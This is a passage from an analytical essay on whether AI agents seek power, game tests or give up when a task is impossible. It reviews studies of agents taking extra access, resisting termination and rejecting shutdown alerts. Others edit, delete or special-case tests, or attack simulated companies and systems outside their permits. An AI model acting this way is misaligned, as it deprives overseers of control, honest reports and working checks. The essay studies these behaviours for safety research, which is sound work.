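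*Instrumental Choices* counts shortcuts whether or not they help with the task. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for something closer to general power-seeking, counting cases only if an agent acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what its task required. For example, an agent asked to secure a server might also give itself permanent access to it. Seven models worked as system administrators on a simulated machine, doing ten tasks in a row, for 2,800 tasks in all. A language model flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4 per cent of the tasks.

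The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these figures may be too high, because Gemini often finished a task and began the next one on the list before anyone asked it to, guessing the instructions from the title. Azarm and colleagues think much of what the judge flagged in Gemini was this kind of confusion rather than strategy.

Threatening the agents with termination did not raise the overall rate of flagged tasks. The judge flagged 2 per cent of tasks in the ordinary condition, and 1 per cent when the agents had been warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. When Claude Opus 4.6's score fell below that threshold, it went back and tried to fix tasks it had failed earlier, and said it was doing so to avoid termination. This was self-preservation, but it took the form of doing more of the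 assigned work, and the model never gave itself extra privileges or hid what it was doing.

Opus 4.6 also rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts telling it to abandon its work, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40 per cent. These refusals are poor evidence of a desire to keep running, because both models gave reasons for thinking the alerts might be fake. Opus, for instance, pointed out that they had come as user messages rather than system messages. The models were wrong, since the alerts contained the correct code.

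*SysAdmin* contains one result about difficulty. The rate of power-seeking was 1.0 per cent in tasks that took an agent five turns or fewer, and 8.7 per cent in those that took 16 to 20. The pattern remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same task. But more turns also give an agent more opportunities to seek power. If short tasks took four turns on average and every turn carried the same small risk, a task of 18 turns would have a rate of about 4.4 per cent, so opportunity alone could explain roughly half of the result. Power-seeking can also lengthen a task, because unnecessary actions use up turns. The link was significant within the runs of only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2.

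None of these experiments deliberately made a task harder to compute while keeping it possible to complete honestly. A fair test would resemble the example of the thief's combination lock. Researchers could add combinations and see whether the agent fetched the faster machine more often as the search grew longer, and whether it kept the machine after the lock opened.

Other studies score what models write instead of what they do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model rates each response from 0 to 1, and responses rated above 0.5 count as instrumental. According to the paper, a high rate of instrumental responses does not establish that a model has a matching internal goal. The empowerment estimates for language-model agents described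 earlier do not establish this either.

### Gaming the test, giving up or asking for help

Seeking power is only one way an agent can respond to an impossible task, and apparently not the most common. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for existing programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written descriptions. For instance, the description might imply that a function should return 2 while a test required 3. They told agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests. Any agent whose program passed had therefore broken the instructions.

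GPT-5 passed the tests for repairs to real software projects 76 per cent of the time when one expected answer had been changed, and 54 per cent of the time when the tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned its expected answer, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

Such an agent has made its goal easier to meet, much as Armstrong's chess player did by making losing its goal, but it has not gained any power. This usually takes fewer resources than solving the problem, so an agent whose goal is out of reach may do this instead of seeking power. It can do so only if its goal is to score well on a measure that it can change or falsely satisfy. Minsky's machine could not make a theorem true by editing the proof checker, although a machine whose only goal was to have the checker accept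 its proof might try.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the setting. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated 2.9 per cent of the time. On such problems with contradictory tests, its rate fell from 92 per cent under a loose instruction to pass all the tests to 1 per cent under the strict one. Letting agents try again after failing raised the average rate on software repairs from 33 to 38 per cent. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero but made agents worse at ordinary problems.

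Giving up also prevents cheating, because the agent stops before it finds a way to cheat, but it leaves more hard tasks unfinished. In the *SysAdmin* experiment, Grok 4 Fast tried a difficult task for four or five turns and moved on. It never opened the test files, and Azarm and colleagues found no test-gaming in its 400 tasks, but it completed at most 43 per cent of them in any condition. GPT-5.2 completed as many as 75 per cent, but it deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns to set up a server.

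Several experiments gave agents an approved way to stop or report a problem.

| Agent and task | Misbehaviour without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contradictory software tests | 54% | 9% |
| o3, contradictory software tests | 49% | 12% |
| Two Gemini models, blocked office tasks | 13 of 18 runs | 4 of 18 runs |

The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 in the software tests. In the Gemini experiment, reminding the models of the policy worked as well as giving them a way to report the obstruction. Still, the results resemble what happened when Anthropic's research model could end its task without penalty. If these agents' final goal had been to finish the task, permission to stop would have been worthless to them. Most of them behaved more like employees who want an acceptable way to be done with an assignment and cut corners when they see none.

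### What training teaches an agent to do when stuck

An agent may look for access because it has reasoned that access would help, or because looking for access when stuck has worked before. Training clearly matters, because models trained differently behave very differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack around a task that a model could not complete honestly. The attack would have been equally useful to every model tested, but none of the eight standard Claude models attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

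In another simulation, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Every model that did serious harm had also correctly described its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake.

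Ordinary training can accidentally teach agents to probe and exploit their environment when their tools fail, which Axios reports happened increasingly in one of OpenAI's training runs. Training can also discourage this behavior. Anthropic sometimes makes an ordinary task impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while a version trained from the same starting point with a wider range of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

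Habit and reasoning can overlap. A language-model agent could learn from the results of its tasks that passwords, credits and wider access are worth having, just as AlphaZero learned the value of pieces from its games. That would support premise 2 of the argument. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* ignored shortcuts that had stopped being useful, so whatever they had learned, they still responded to whether a shortcut was useful. But an agent can also act on a habit where it serves no purpose, and ROME's mining may be an example.
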